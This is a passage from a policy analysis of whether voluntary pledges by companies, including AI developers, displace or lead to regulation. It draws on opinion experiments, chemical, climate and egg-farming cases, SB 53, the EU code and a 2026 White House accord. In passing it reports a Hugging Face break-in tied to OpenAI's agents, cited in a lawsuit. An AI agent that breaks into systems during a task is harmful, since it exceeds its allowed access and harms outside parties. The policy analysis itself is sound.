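Malhotra's participants responded to hypothetical efforts, while Kim and colleagues used material that Coca-Cola, Walmart and Friends of the Earth had published. Researchers can specify in a hypothetical scenario that every company in an industry has changed its conduct, and participants have little reason to doubt it. Outside an experiment, people come across a pledge in an advertisement or a news story and may not believe it. Many also assume that large companies already do something similar, so another pledge does little to change their views.

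The studies also differ in how many companies act. If only Walmart limits an insecticide, other shops can still sell it, so a law looks more necessary than it would if every shop limited it. This could explain why single-company pledges have had little effect, but not the failed replication, which also tested action by a whole industry.

Studies also differ in whether they compare people with themselves or with others. In a *between-person* comparison, one group hears about the voluntary effort, another doesn't, and researchers compare the groups' average ratings of a law. In a *within-person* comparison, the same people rate a law with and without the effort. This is more precise, because a person's general dislike of regulation affects both ratings and cancels out. But participants can see what changed between the two questions and may think they are supposed to react to it.

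The Walmart experiment allowed both comparisons. The rise was about 3 points between different people and about 5 points when the same people were asked twice, so asking twice may exaggerate people's reactions. But the replication of Malhotra's result also asked the same people twice, and it found almost no effect. The type of comparison therefore explains the disagreement no better than the number of companies does.

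Chance may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues picked the issue on which the earlier experiments had found the most crowding out. When researchers measure six effects with some error, the largest is likely to be an overestimate, so a repeat will usually find a smaller effect. People's opinions of corporate pledges may also have changed in the years between the studies. Neither obviously explains why a drop of 10 points or more shrank to less than 2.

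Experiments on the same question can also give different answers because of many small choices in their design. In *Collective Evidence on Behavioral Interventions Targeting Carbon Pricing Support*, Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues (2025) had 55 research teams each design an experiment on whether a short activity could raise support for a price on carbon. One team had people talk to a chatbot about a carbon tax, and another had them write a letter to future generations. More than 20,000 Americans took part, with about 175 in each condition.

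The average effect was positive but very small. Some activities reduced support, and most teams had expected their own to work better than it did. After allowing for chance, the designs' effects had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 on the *d* scale. None of these experiments tested crowding out, but they show that one design can easily produce a small rise and another a small fall. Variation of that size probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the carbon-tax experiments, where support fell by 0.30 on average, and the Walmart experiment, where it rose by about 0.14.

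Cost may account for some of the rest. A carbon tax raises people's own bills, whereas a ban on an insecticide costs most people little, so they have less reason to look for an alternative to the ban. The evidence from the carbon-tax experiments is mixed. Support for the tax recovered when people heard that other taxes could fall. But the default reduced support by about 8 points whether or not the researchers emphasised how much the tax would add to heating and transport costs.

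Given these experiments, one company's pledge is unlikely to do much to reduce public demand for a law. The effect of industry-wide pledges is less certain, because one large set of experiments found a substantial drop in demand and one replication found almost none. The drop is clearest when people consider a cheap public policy alongside one that would cost them money.

### What the public already thinks about regulating AI

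No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about AI companies' pledges changes people's support for regulating AI, though researchers have measured what people want.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran an experiment in seven countries in which people chose between different packages of AI rules. People strongly supported regulation. They generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones.

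American polling is consistent with this. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 65 percent of voters preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. Voters also preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, by 62 percent to 24.

These polls show that years of pledges have not persuaded most people to leave safety to the companies, but the pledges may still have reduced support for required review. The poll's 65 percent support would look just as reassuring if support would have been 75 percent without the pledges.

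According to the AI Policy Institute, 57 percent of voters in the survey preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent preferred a ban to a data centre with mandatory safeguards. This drop may not be crowding out, because voters had to choose one option, whereas people in the carbon-tax experiments could have both. The safeguards were also compulsory, so voters who gave up a ban for them may have wanted enforceable rules all along.

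A direct experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could tell one group nothing, tell a second about the White House accord, and tell a third about the accord and that nobody enforces it. Everyone would then rate two laws, one that made the accord's terms compulsory and another that went much further. If opinions varied as much as in the Walmart study, about 70 people per group would be enough to detect a 10-point change. Detecting a 3-point change would take about 770 per group, which researchers could still easily recruit for an ordinary online survey.

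### Which conditions AI pledges meet

The White House accord is fairly close to the broad but shallow action in Malhotra's experiments, though no Chinese developer signed it. The effect on public opinion depends on how broad people think an agreement is, and a voter who sees the heads of OpenAI, Google and Meta sign the same document may well think the whole industry has signed. Pledges by one company, such as Anthropic's safety framework, are more like the Coca-Cola and Walmart cases.

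Some AI pledges include a reminder that they are temporary. Wang and colleagues note that the companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Such a reminder could work like the note about the green default, by leading people to expect further measures. But it can only affect people who know about it, and probably far fewer people read the terms of an agreement than see a photograph of the signing.

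Many people also distrust AI companies. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 43 percent thought the regulations AI companies propose were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. The question was about proposed regulations, and people might judge pledges differently.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI companies write, check and revise their pledges on their own. This gives people reason to distrust the pledges, and those who know it should be slower to conclude from a pledge that the problem is under control, which would limit crowding out. But a third of the people in Verasight's poll were unsure about the companies' motives, and they may be easier to reassure.

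Distrust could also weaken the opposite effect, in which voluntary measures increase demand for regulation. In the Walmart experiment, support for regulation was higher among people who thought the company was unlikely to resist it. A pledge from an AI company that openly asks for a law may encourage people to believe the company won't resist regulation, as Dario Amodei's calls for legislation might. A pledge that officials present as making a law unnecessary would probably discourage that belief. The same pledge could therefore raise or lower public demand for regulation, depending on what its signatories say about regulation when they sign it.

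If the explanation for the carbon-tax results is right, the effect of pledges also depends on how much a measure would burden voters. Voters would notice almost no burden from required testing of new models, so they have little reason to accept a pledge in its place. A law that made a popular chatbot slower, more expensive or unavailable would be more like a carbon tax. Pledges would then be most likely to reduce support for the most demanding measures, such as a long halt to development, and least likely to affect support for safety tests.

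Participants in an experiment have to read about a pledge, but most voters may never hear of one. If one voter in ten hears of a pledge and those who do lower their support for a law by 10 points, average support falls by 1 point. Officials, journalists and campaigners follow AI policy more closely and would notice more pledges. The officials in Malhotra's study had the lowest initial support for strict rules, and that support fell by 9 points. Officials may therefore be a more important audience than the public, though far fewer experiments have studied them.

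The pension experiment suggests that a cheap measure reduces support only for stronger measures against the same problem. If so, a ban on cruelty to chatbots should not affect support for laws against AI-assisted weapons, provided people see these as separate issues. Some people may instead take any sign of care from an AI company as evidence that it is careful in general.

Many people have probably never considered a law to protect AI systems themselves, so the ban has little existing support to reduce. Anthropic is also acting almost alone, and Malhotra's experiments suggest this would have little effect on public support even on an established issue. Hearing of the ban could make some people take the idea of protecting AI systems seriously for the first time, as Dana and Nadler's results suggest, but it could also make others think the idea is absurd.

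## When voluntary measures became law and when they delayed it

Most American voters want the government to review the most capable AI models, but Congress has not required it. Companies' promises may be part of the reason, but most of them are too recent for anyone to know. Other industries made similar promises decades ago, and researchers have had time to study what happened next.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

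In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and informing people living near their plants. For more than a decade, the American programme did not require outside inspections, and members had little reason to fear being punished for ignoring the codes.

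Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, and that members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined.

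But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also found that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If this explains the different results for accidents and pollution, AI companies would keep promises to protect their model weights from theft better than promises to prevent strangers from misusing their models.

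Responsible Care did not stop Congress from acting on pollution. A 1986 law already required factories to report their toxic releases, and in 1990 Congress added rules on preventing chemical accidents. Researchers could check the members' performance only by using data reported under the 1986 law.

The chemical industry's record on security looks more like delay. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its trade association added a security code to Responsible Care. In July 2002 a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill requiring security measures, but the industry lobbied against it and the full Senate never voted on it. Congress did not authorise such rules until 2006. The code gave the industry an argument against the bill, but the lobbying might have succeeded without it.

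### Germany's climate declaration

In March 1995, Germany's main industry associations promised special efforts to cut energy use or carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20 percent between 1987 and 2005. The promise was part of an open bargain in which the government shelved an energy tax and put off a planned rule on industrial waste heat.

The promise was weak because "up to 20 percent" includes zero, a target per unit of output allows total emissions to rise, and the baseline counted eight years of improvements companies had already made. A year later, while the declaration was still being used instead of a law, the associations strengthened it by dropping "up to", moving the baseline to 1990 and letting an economic research institute monitor their progress.

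The tax came in 1999, after voters had replaced the government with a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. Manufacturers initially paid only a fifth of the standard rates on most of their energy use. The declaration may have delayed the tax by up to four years. But the old government had wanted a Europe-wide tax, which other countries opposed, so it might not have passed a German one even without the declaration.

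Even a short delay can cancel the benefit of a weak measure. Suppose a pledge removes a share *p* of the harm each year and a law would remove a larger share *L*. If the law would have arrived after *T* years without the pledge, the pledge does net harm once it delays the law by more than

D = pT / (L − p)

years. For example, if the pledge removes 5 percent of the harm, the law would remove 50 percent, and the law was six years away, D is 0.3 / 0.45, or about eight months.

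### Fewer inspections under the 33/50 programme

A voluntary measure can also weaken enforcement of existing laws. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined the 33/50 programme, and total releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of the target.

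Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam found that companies that joined the voluntary program released less pollution and that regulators then inspected them less often. The drop in inspections is a loss only if those inspections would have prevented harm. An agency with few inspectors is right to send them to the worst polluters if the companies it trusts really are cleaner.

It is disputed whether joining the programme made companies cleaner. Reductions were measured from 1988, so they included some made before the programme began, and the law already required companies to phase out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. When Gamper-Rabindran left those two out, she found that joining had not reduced releases in most of the main industries. If she is right, some companies got fewer inspections without becoming cleaner.

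Government testers of AI face a similar choice, because they have too few staff to examine every model thoroughly. Before spending less time on companies that have signed a pledge, they should check that those companies' models are safer.

### Farm animals

Campaigners for farm animals have argued for decades about whether modest reforms lead to stronger ones. The legal scholar Gary Francione argues that such reforms make people more comfortable with using animals. Others expect each reform to make the next one easier. The dispute resembles the one over AI welfare because in both cases the possible victims cannot campaign, vote or sue.

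California is the best case for the stepping-stone view. In 2008, voters approved Proposition 2, which required egg producers to give hens enough room to turn around and spread their wings. It did not set a minimum area, and some producers thought larger cages would comply. In 2018, voters approved Proposition 12, which required cage-free housing from 2022 and covered eggs from other states. About 63 percent voted yes both times, although the second measure was much stricter. After ten years, the weaker reform evidently had not made most voters complacent, though it may not have caused the stronger one either.

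Proposition 12 also used a voluntary standard to set the floor space that cage-free hens must have. It refers to guidelines that the egg industry's own trade group had published in 2017. Many producers already needed such guidelines because large food companies had been promising since about 2015 to buy only cage-free eggs.

The European Union's experience is less encouraging. A 1999 directive banned bare cages for hens from 2012 but allowed "enriched" cages with a perch and a nest. Austria later banned enriched cages too. After about 1.4 million people signed a petition, the European Commission promised in 2021 that it would propose an end to cages across the EU by the close of 2023, but it missed that deadline for the proposal. Farmers who had paid for enriched cages had a new reason to oppose a full ban. A weak standard can create opposition to a stronger one whenever people have to invest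 in meeting it. An AI company that builds its testing around one benchmark may likewise oppose a law that requires a better one.

Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak and Maya Mathur tested the complacency claim in a 2022 experiment with about 1,500 Americans. People who read about welfare reforms were not significantly more or less opposed to animal farming than people who read about something unrelated. Jayson Lusk found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs in the San Francisco area rose with news coverage of Proposition 2. These results are evidence against a strong complacency effect, at least in the short term. They do not show that reforms lead people to oppose animal farming altogether, and Americans now eat more chicken than they did in 2008.

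### From safety frameworks to law

AI safety frameworks went from voluntary documents to legal requirements in about two years. After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to do the same. California and the EU then based rules on such documents.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required AI developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down. In September 2025, he signed a weaker law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

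*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions, but they must disclose their evidence, and government bodies can check their claims. A rule written too early may be ineffective and hard to remove, while waiting leaves the public exposed, so the disclosures are also meant to help lawmakers write better rules later.

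The EU's AI Act makes companies assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful general-purpose models. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Practice | Before these laws | California | EU |
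|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Voluntary | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories of the code must write one and give it to regulators |
| Testing for severe risks | Voluntary | Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments | The Act requires testing |
| Outside testers | Voluntary | Companies must disclose how far they used them | The code requires them, with exceptions |
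| Reporting serious incidents | Voluntary | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Act requires it |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Voluntary | Depends on the company's own framework | Signatories agree not to proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

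California's law makes it riskier for a company to publish a framework and ignore it. It also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, and the law did not require it to get anyone's permission. The $1 million fine is also small, equal to less than eleven minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

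The voluntary frameworks probably influenced the content of these laws more than the decision to pass them. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, and the EU began working on its AI Act before the first framework appeared. But the frameworks gave lawmakers practices that the leading companies had already accepted, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

In August 2025, OpenAI openly sought to use voluntary measures in place of legal ones. It asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Such a rule could spare companies duplicate work, but it would also let them choose the weakest agreement that qualified.

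Ziosi reports that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and calls it a "critical first step" that California will need to strengthen. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in cite the law to argue that the company can't use its agents' autonomy as an excuse.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the accord covers more than future systems that surpass people.

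The document is two pages long and asks each company to take four steps, which Mascellino describes:

1. Set up internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. Form an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
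3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

These steps go further than California's law in two ways, since the law doesn't require a company to hire an auditor or set up a board committee. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish the findings. A company could receive a damning audit and release its model the next day without the public learning of the findings or the decision to release the model despite them.

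Financial auditing shows why it matters who supervises the auditors. American accountants largely policed their own profession until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Nobody inspects the auditors under the accord, so a company could choose one it expects to be lenient.

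The accord has no enforcer and no penalty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". When asked about misuse of AI, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The FTC might still bring a case against a company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor, but the accord doesn't add to its power to do so.

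The accord also may not have required much that was new. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. The accord's value therefore depends partly on whether it makes the slower signatories catch up.

Its most important statement for future regulation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. This leaves open the possibility of a law but gives no date or condition for passing one.

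### What happened in Congress

Senators had been working on a much stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Those talks were in trouble before anyone signed the accord. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. The signing can't have caused the stall, though senators who knew the accord was coming might have felt less urgency.

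That week, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 1 October 2026). One objection stops a bill that a senator tries to pass by unanimous consent. The timing fits the claim that the accord displaced a law, but a bill that needs every senator's consent could easily have failed without the accord.

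House Speaker Mike Johnson gave other reasons for the lack of legislation. He told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force and that consensus was "elusive".

### From September to December

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC in charge (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC, which Trump had left out of his list in September, therefore gained a role in overseeing the companies.

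The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It told companies to report incidents in which their models misbehaved. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning sounds firmer than the accord, but the companies' commitments remained voluntary.

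In November, Amodei called for binding rules in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit.

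Trump said early in November that he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

The task force and the six companies then agreed on dates for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments that the White House published on 3 December:

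| Step | What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

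Outsiders could hardly check the September text, but they can check some of these commitments, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. Stan notes, however, that no deadline applies to finishing the audits. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), adds that the companies and the government have not fully defined which "key areas" the controls must monitor. A company could therefore meet every deadline while defining those areas narrowly and taking years to finish its audit.

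### A substitute for law or a draft of one

The main evidence for calling the accord a substitute for law is what Trump said and did. He praised the companies for "self-policing" and promised on the same day never to stifle AI's growth. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On this reading, the accord lets officials respond to public concern about AI without passing a law.

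Those who see the accord as a draft can point to the sentence about codification and to the deadlines, which the task force added within ten weeks. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, takes a position between these readings, arguing that self-regulation can be effective but needs the government's collaboration.

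The events so far fit a third account at least as well, which is that the accord did not change the prospects for a law. Trump opposed regulation before and after the signing, and the Senate talks had already stalled. Amodei asked for binding rules after signing, so the accord evidently did not satisfy him.

To test these accounts, researchers could count how often members of Congress who oppose AI bills, including Warner's, cite the accord as a reason to wait. They could also examine the signatories' lobbying. A company is treating the accord as a substitute for law if it cites the accord to argue against compulsory audits, and as a draft of the law if it asks Congress to make the same audits compulsory.

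State legislatures offer a better comparison because many of them consider AI bills at the same time. The accord covers audits and dangerous abilities but not, for example, chatbots for children. If the accord is displacing laws, audit bills should do worse after September 2026 than bills on children's chatbots, with each kind measured against its own earlier record. If lawmakers are using the accord as a draft, audit bills should do better and include its four steps. Other events, such as a serious accident, could affect one kind of bill more than the other, so researchers would need to look at several states and subjects.

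A federal law based on the accord might not be progress. If Congress made the four steps compulsory but set no penalty, and also overrode state laws as the September draft would have done, it could replace California's duties to publish and report with an audit that only the companies' directors read. A fair assessment of such a bill would compare it with the state laws it would replace as well as with the accord.

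### What the cases that became law had in common

In California and Germany, people who had not made a bargain with the industry passed the law. California's voters could write rules for egg producers without the legislature, and Germany needed a new government to pass its tax. A federal AI law is harder to pass because the president who negotiated the accord can veto a law that replaces it. State legislatures can still act unless Congress stops them.

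The voluntary measures that lawmakers reused were detailed. The egg industry's guidelines specified floor space, and the AI frameworks specified tests and responses. Detailed terms save lawmakers work and make it harder for an industry to call a rule impractical, but they do not guarantee that a law will follow. The 33/50 programme had exact targets, and the EPA ended it without turning them into a general rule.

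Some companies also stood to gain from binding their competitors. A law requiring safety frameworks burdens a company that already publishes one less than it burdens a careless rival. This helps a bill pass, but it also tends to keep the law close to what the leading companies already do. SB 53 requires them to publish their frameworks, but it doesn't require the step that would burden them most, holding back a model that their own framework would let them release.

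Finally, supporters of regulation kept asking for more. Animal campaigners returned to California's voters ten years after their first success, and state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill. This resembles the foot-in-the-door experiments, in which researchers followed a small request with a larger one.

These cases are few and well known, so they may misrepresent what usually happens. A better study would list every voluntary programme in several industries, including the forgotten ones, and compare those that became law with those that did not. It would also need to record how much lawmakers wanted a law beforehand, since strong demand can lead to both a voluntary programme and a law.

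Lawmakers can borrow little detailed text from the accord until the companies write their minimum standards, which are due by 31 January. If those standards specify tests and the results that would stop a release, a legislature could copy them into a bill and add a penalty. Lawmakers will have to start from the two pages signed in September if the companies keep the standards private.

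## How to adopt a cheap measure without losing the stronger one

People usually have to decide on a cheap measure before anyone knows how it will affect stronger ones. They can roughly calculate how large the side effect would have to be to matter, and a company can reduce that effect through the way it adopts the measure.

### The break-even calculation

Let *b* be the good that the cheap measure does by itself, minus its cost. Let *V* be the good that the stronger safeguard would do, and *d* the amount by which the cheap measure lowers the chance that anyone adopts the safeguard. The cheap measure is worth adopting only if

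b > d × V

In the earlier invented example, *b* = 1 and *V* = 50, so a fall of two percentage points in the chance of getting the stronger measure cancels the benefit (0.02 × 50 = 1), and a rise of two points doubles it. A fall of four points leaves a net loss of 1. A measure that does slightly more harm than good by itself can still be justified if it makes the stronger one sufficiently more likely. With *b* = −0.5 and a rise of two points, the total is still 0.5.

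Dividing *b* by *V* gives the break-even fall, here 1/50, or two percentage points. An adopter who can't estimate *d* may still be able to judge whether it exceeds that figure. An adopter with several estimates can average them, weighting each by its probability. For example, a 30 percent chance of a four-point fall, a 20 percent chance of a three-point rise and a 50 percent chance of no effect average out to a fall of 0.6 points. The expected loss is then 0.3, less than the benefit of 1, so the measure is still worth adopting.

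A cheap measure also can't reduce a safeguard's chance of adoption below zero. If a law had only a 1 percent chance of passing, the measure can reduce its expected benefit by at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. That chance depends on the period considered, since a law with no chance this year may have a good one over the next five. The calculation also assumes that the two benefits don't overlap. If the safeguard would provide the cheap measure's benefit anyway, *b* should count only the benefit gained before the safeguard takes effect.

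Opinion experiments can't measure *d* directly, because a 10-point fall in support for a law doesn't mean a 10-point fall in its chance of passing. Suppose a state holds a referendum and forecasts of the result are typically off by 3 points. A drop in forecast support from 65 to 62 percent leaves the proposal almost certain to pass, but a drop from 52 to 49 percent cuts its chance of passing from about 75 to 37 percent. In Congress, public support and passage are less closely linked. A single objection, which Belmore attributes to Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, stopped Senator Warner's bill, and it would have done so even if every voter had supported the bill.

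### A procedure for adopting cheap measures

Seven steps could make a cheap measure less likely to displace a stronger one:

1. Name the stronger safeguard before announcing the cheap measure.
2. State how little the cheap measure achieves.
3. Set a date or a trigger for the next step.
4. Name the person responsible for it.
5. Publish what the measure costs.
6. Let outsiders check.
7. Set an expiry date.

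Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. A direct experiment supports the second step, but support for the other steps comes only from the records of companies and industries and from ordinary reasoning.

A company that names the stronger safeguard first can't later claim that its goal was whatever it had already done. In the foot-in-the-door experiments, a larger request always followed the small one, and a company that names the safeguard invites others to make that larger request. But the experimenters didn't announce the second request in advance, and people who know about it may refuse the first. A company that has to name an expensive safeguard might adopt nothing. Recording the safeguard in the board's minutes is a weaker alternative that makes this less likely.

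The evidence for stating a measure's limits comes from the carbon-tax experiment, in which support for the tax was restored by a note on how little the cheap policy did. The experiment was small and concerned government policies, so people might respond differently to a company's pledge. Participants also learned from the note where most emissions come from, so a company that copies it should say where most of the remaining harm lies. The company will lose some good publicity by being this open, and a rival that exaggerates may look better.

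Dates suit work that a company can schedule, such as hiring an auditor, while triggers suit steps that depend on evidence, such as changing a training method once signs of distress pass a certain level. Companies and governments can evade both. The European Commission missed its 2023 deadline for proposing an end to cages, and Anthropic rewrote its safety framework before reaching the most demanding thresholds. Anthropic did meet one of its roadmap goals almost three months early, though it might have done so without a deadline. A deadline can also make staff rush the work. To limit this, a company can commit to publishing, by a set date, its decision on whether to take the next step and its reasons, though this leaves it free to decide against the step.

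Naming a responsible person does little good if that person has no power. Freese (2026) argues in *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism* that society still depends on a company's voluntary restraint if the company sets the danger threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it and bears the losses from stopping. The person therefore needs authority to delay the work, or at least a right to take an objection to the board. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Someone with the authority to delay testing might have prevented the break-in. Such authority slows decisions, and executives may blame the named person for their own failures.

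When a company publishes what a measure costs, people can see how small the measure is. If the company also publishes its safety budget, later figures can show whether the money came from other safety work, but only if the company keeps its definitions fixed. OpenAI's published estimate of how much computing power its monitoring uses suggests that companies can release such figures without revealing much to rivals. There is no direct evidence that publishing these figures protects stronger measures, and companies might compete to spend more instead of to reduce harm.

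The best argument for outside checks comes from the chemical industry, where researchers could judge a voluntary programme only from data that a law had forced factories to report. Outsiders can make some checks without a company's cooperation. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that keeps dated copies of companies' terms, saved Anthropic's new usage policy three weeks before it took effect, so outsiders can compare any later version with it. Deeper checks take staff time and can expose secrets, and a company should limit who can inspect how it protects its model weights.

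An expiry date forces someone to argue for keeping a stopgap that might otherwise become permanent by default. The risk is that the weak measure ends and nothing replaces it. For example, in 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Expiry dates suit pledges meant to fill a gap until a law passes. A promise to store old models should have a review date instead, because the company might delete the models when the promise expired.

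The procedure also takes work, but it can be worth as much as the measure itself. In the invented example, if it reduces the drop in the safeguard's chance of adoption from three percentage points to one, it preserves an expected value of 0.02 × 50 = 1. If a measure is very unlikely to affect a stronger safeguard, it may be enough to state the measure's limits in a sentence and set a date for the next decision.

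### How much evidence to require

A company that sets a trigger has to decide how much evidence should activate it. *Proportional precaution* is the proposal to require more evidence for measures that cost more or are harder to reverse. It suits AI welfare because a developer can do too much or too little for a model, and Long and colleagues argue for a proportionate response to both risks. Saving a model's weights before retiring it would require very little evidence that the model can suffer, while weakening people's control over a dangerous model for the model's sake would require a great deal.

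A calculation with invented numbers shows why reversibility matters. Suppose a welfare measure costs 1 unit a year for ten years and would do 100 units of good if the model can suffer, for a net gain of 90. The company expects to learn within a year whether the model can suffer. If it is free to drop the measure then, a mistake costs only 1. The measure is worth adopting if the chance of suffering, *p*, satisfies

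90p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means *p* must be above about 1.1 percent. If the company has bound itself for all ten years, a mistake costs 10, and *p* must be above 10 percent.

This conflicts somewhat with the rest of the procedure, because a company can easily abandon a promise that is easy to reverse. A company could bind itself to follow the evidence, for instance by agreeing that it may drop the measure only after an outside assessor reports that the model probably can't suffer.

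Proportional precaution can also become an excuse for never taking expensive measures. If nobody can measure suffering in current models, as Xiao and colleagues believe, there may never be enough evidence to justify an expensive measure. A company that adopts the rule should therefore write down in advance which test results would justify one, and pay for the tests. It should also review the combined effect of its measures from time to time, because ten small concessions that each needed little evidence could together weaken its control over a model.

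The rule applies to safety as well. A developer can't take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so it should require stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights than before offering the model on its own servers.

### Signs that a gesture is displacing a safeguard

Outsiders can't observe *d*, but they can watch for signs that a gesture is doing damage. Each has at least one innocent explanation.

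| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of a law cite the gesture | They were already against the law and have found a new argument | Look up how they argued and voted before |
| A deadline passes in silence | The work is late, or finished but confidential | Ask for a dated explanation, and see whether the company meets other deadlines |
| The safety budget falls after an announcement | The whole company is cutting costs, or testing has become cheaper | Compare other departments, similar companies and the amount of testing done |
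| A planned safeguard disappears from company documents | Research showed that it would not work | Look for the research, and for who proposed the change |
| Auditors get less access | A security breach made the company restrict everyone | Find out whether staff and contractors lost access too |
| Campaigners turn to other issues | The harm has fallen, or their funding has ended | Check measures of the harm and the groups' accounts |

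A single sign of displacement should usually change an observer's mind only a little. As an example with invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a pledge is displacing a law. Opponents of the law are 90 percent likely to cite the pledge if it is displacing the law, and 60 percent likely if it isn't, because the pledge is a convenient argument either way. Hearing them cite it raises the estimate only to about 27 percent. Falling support from legislators who used to back the law would be much stronger evidence, because it is less likely to happen without displacement.

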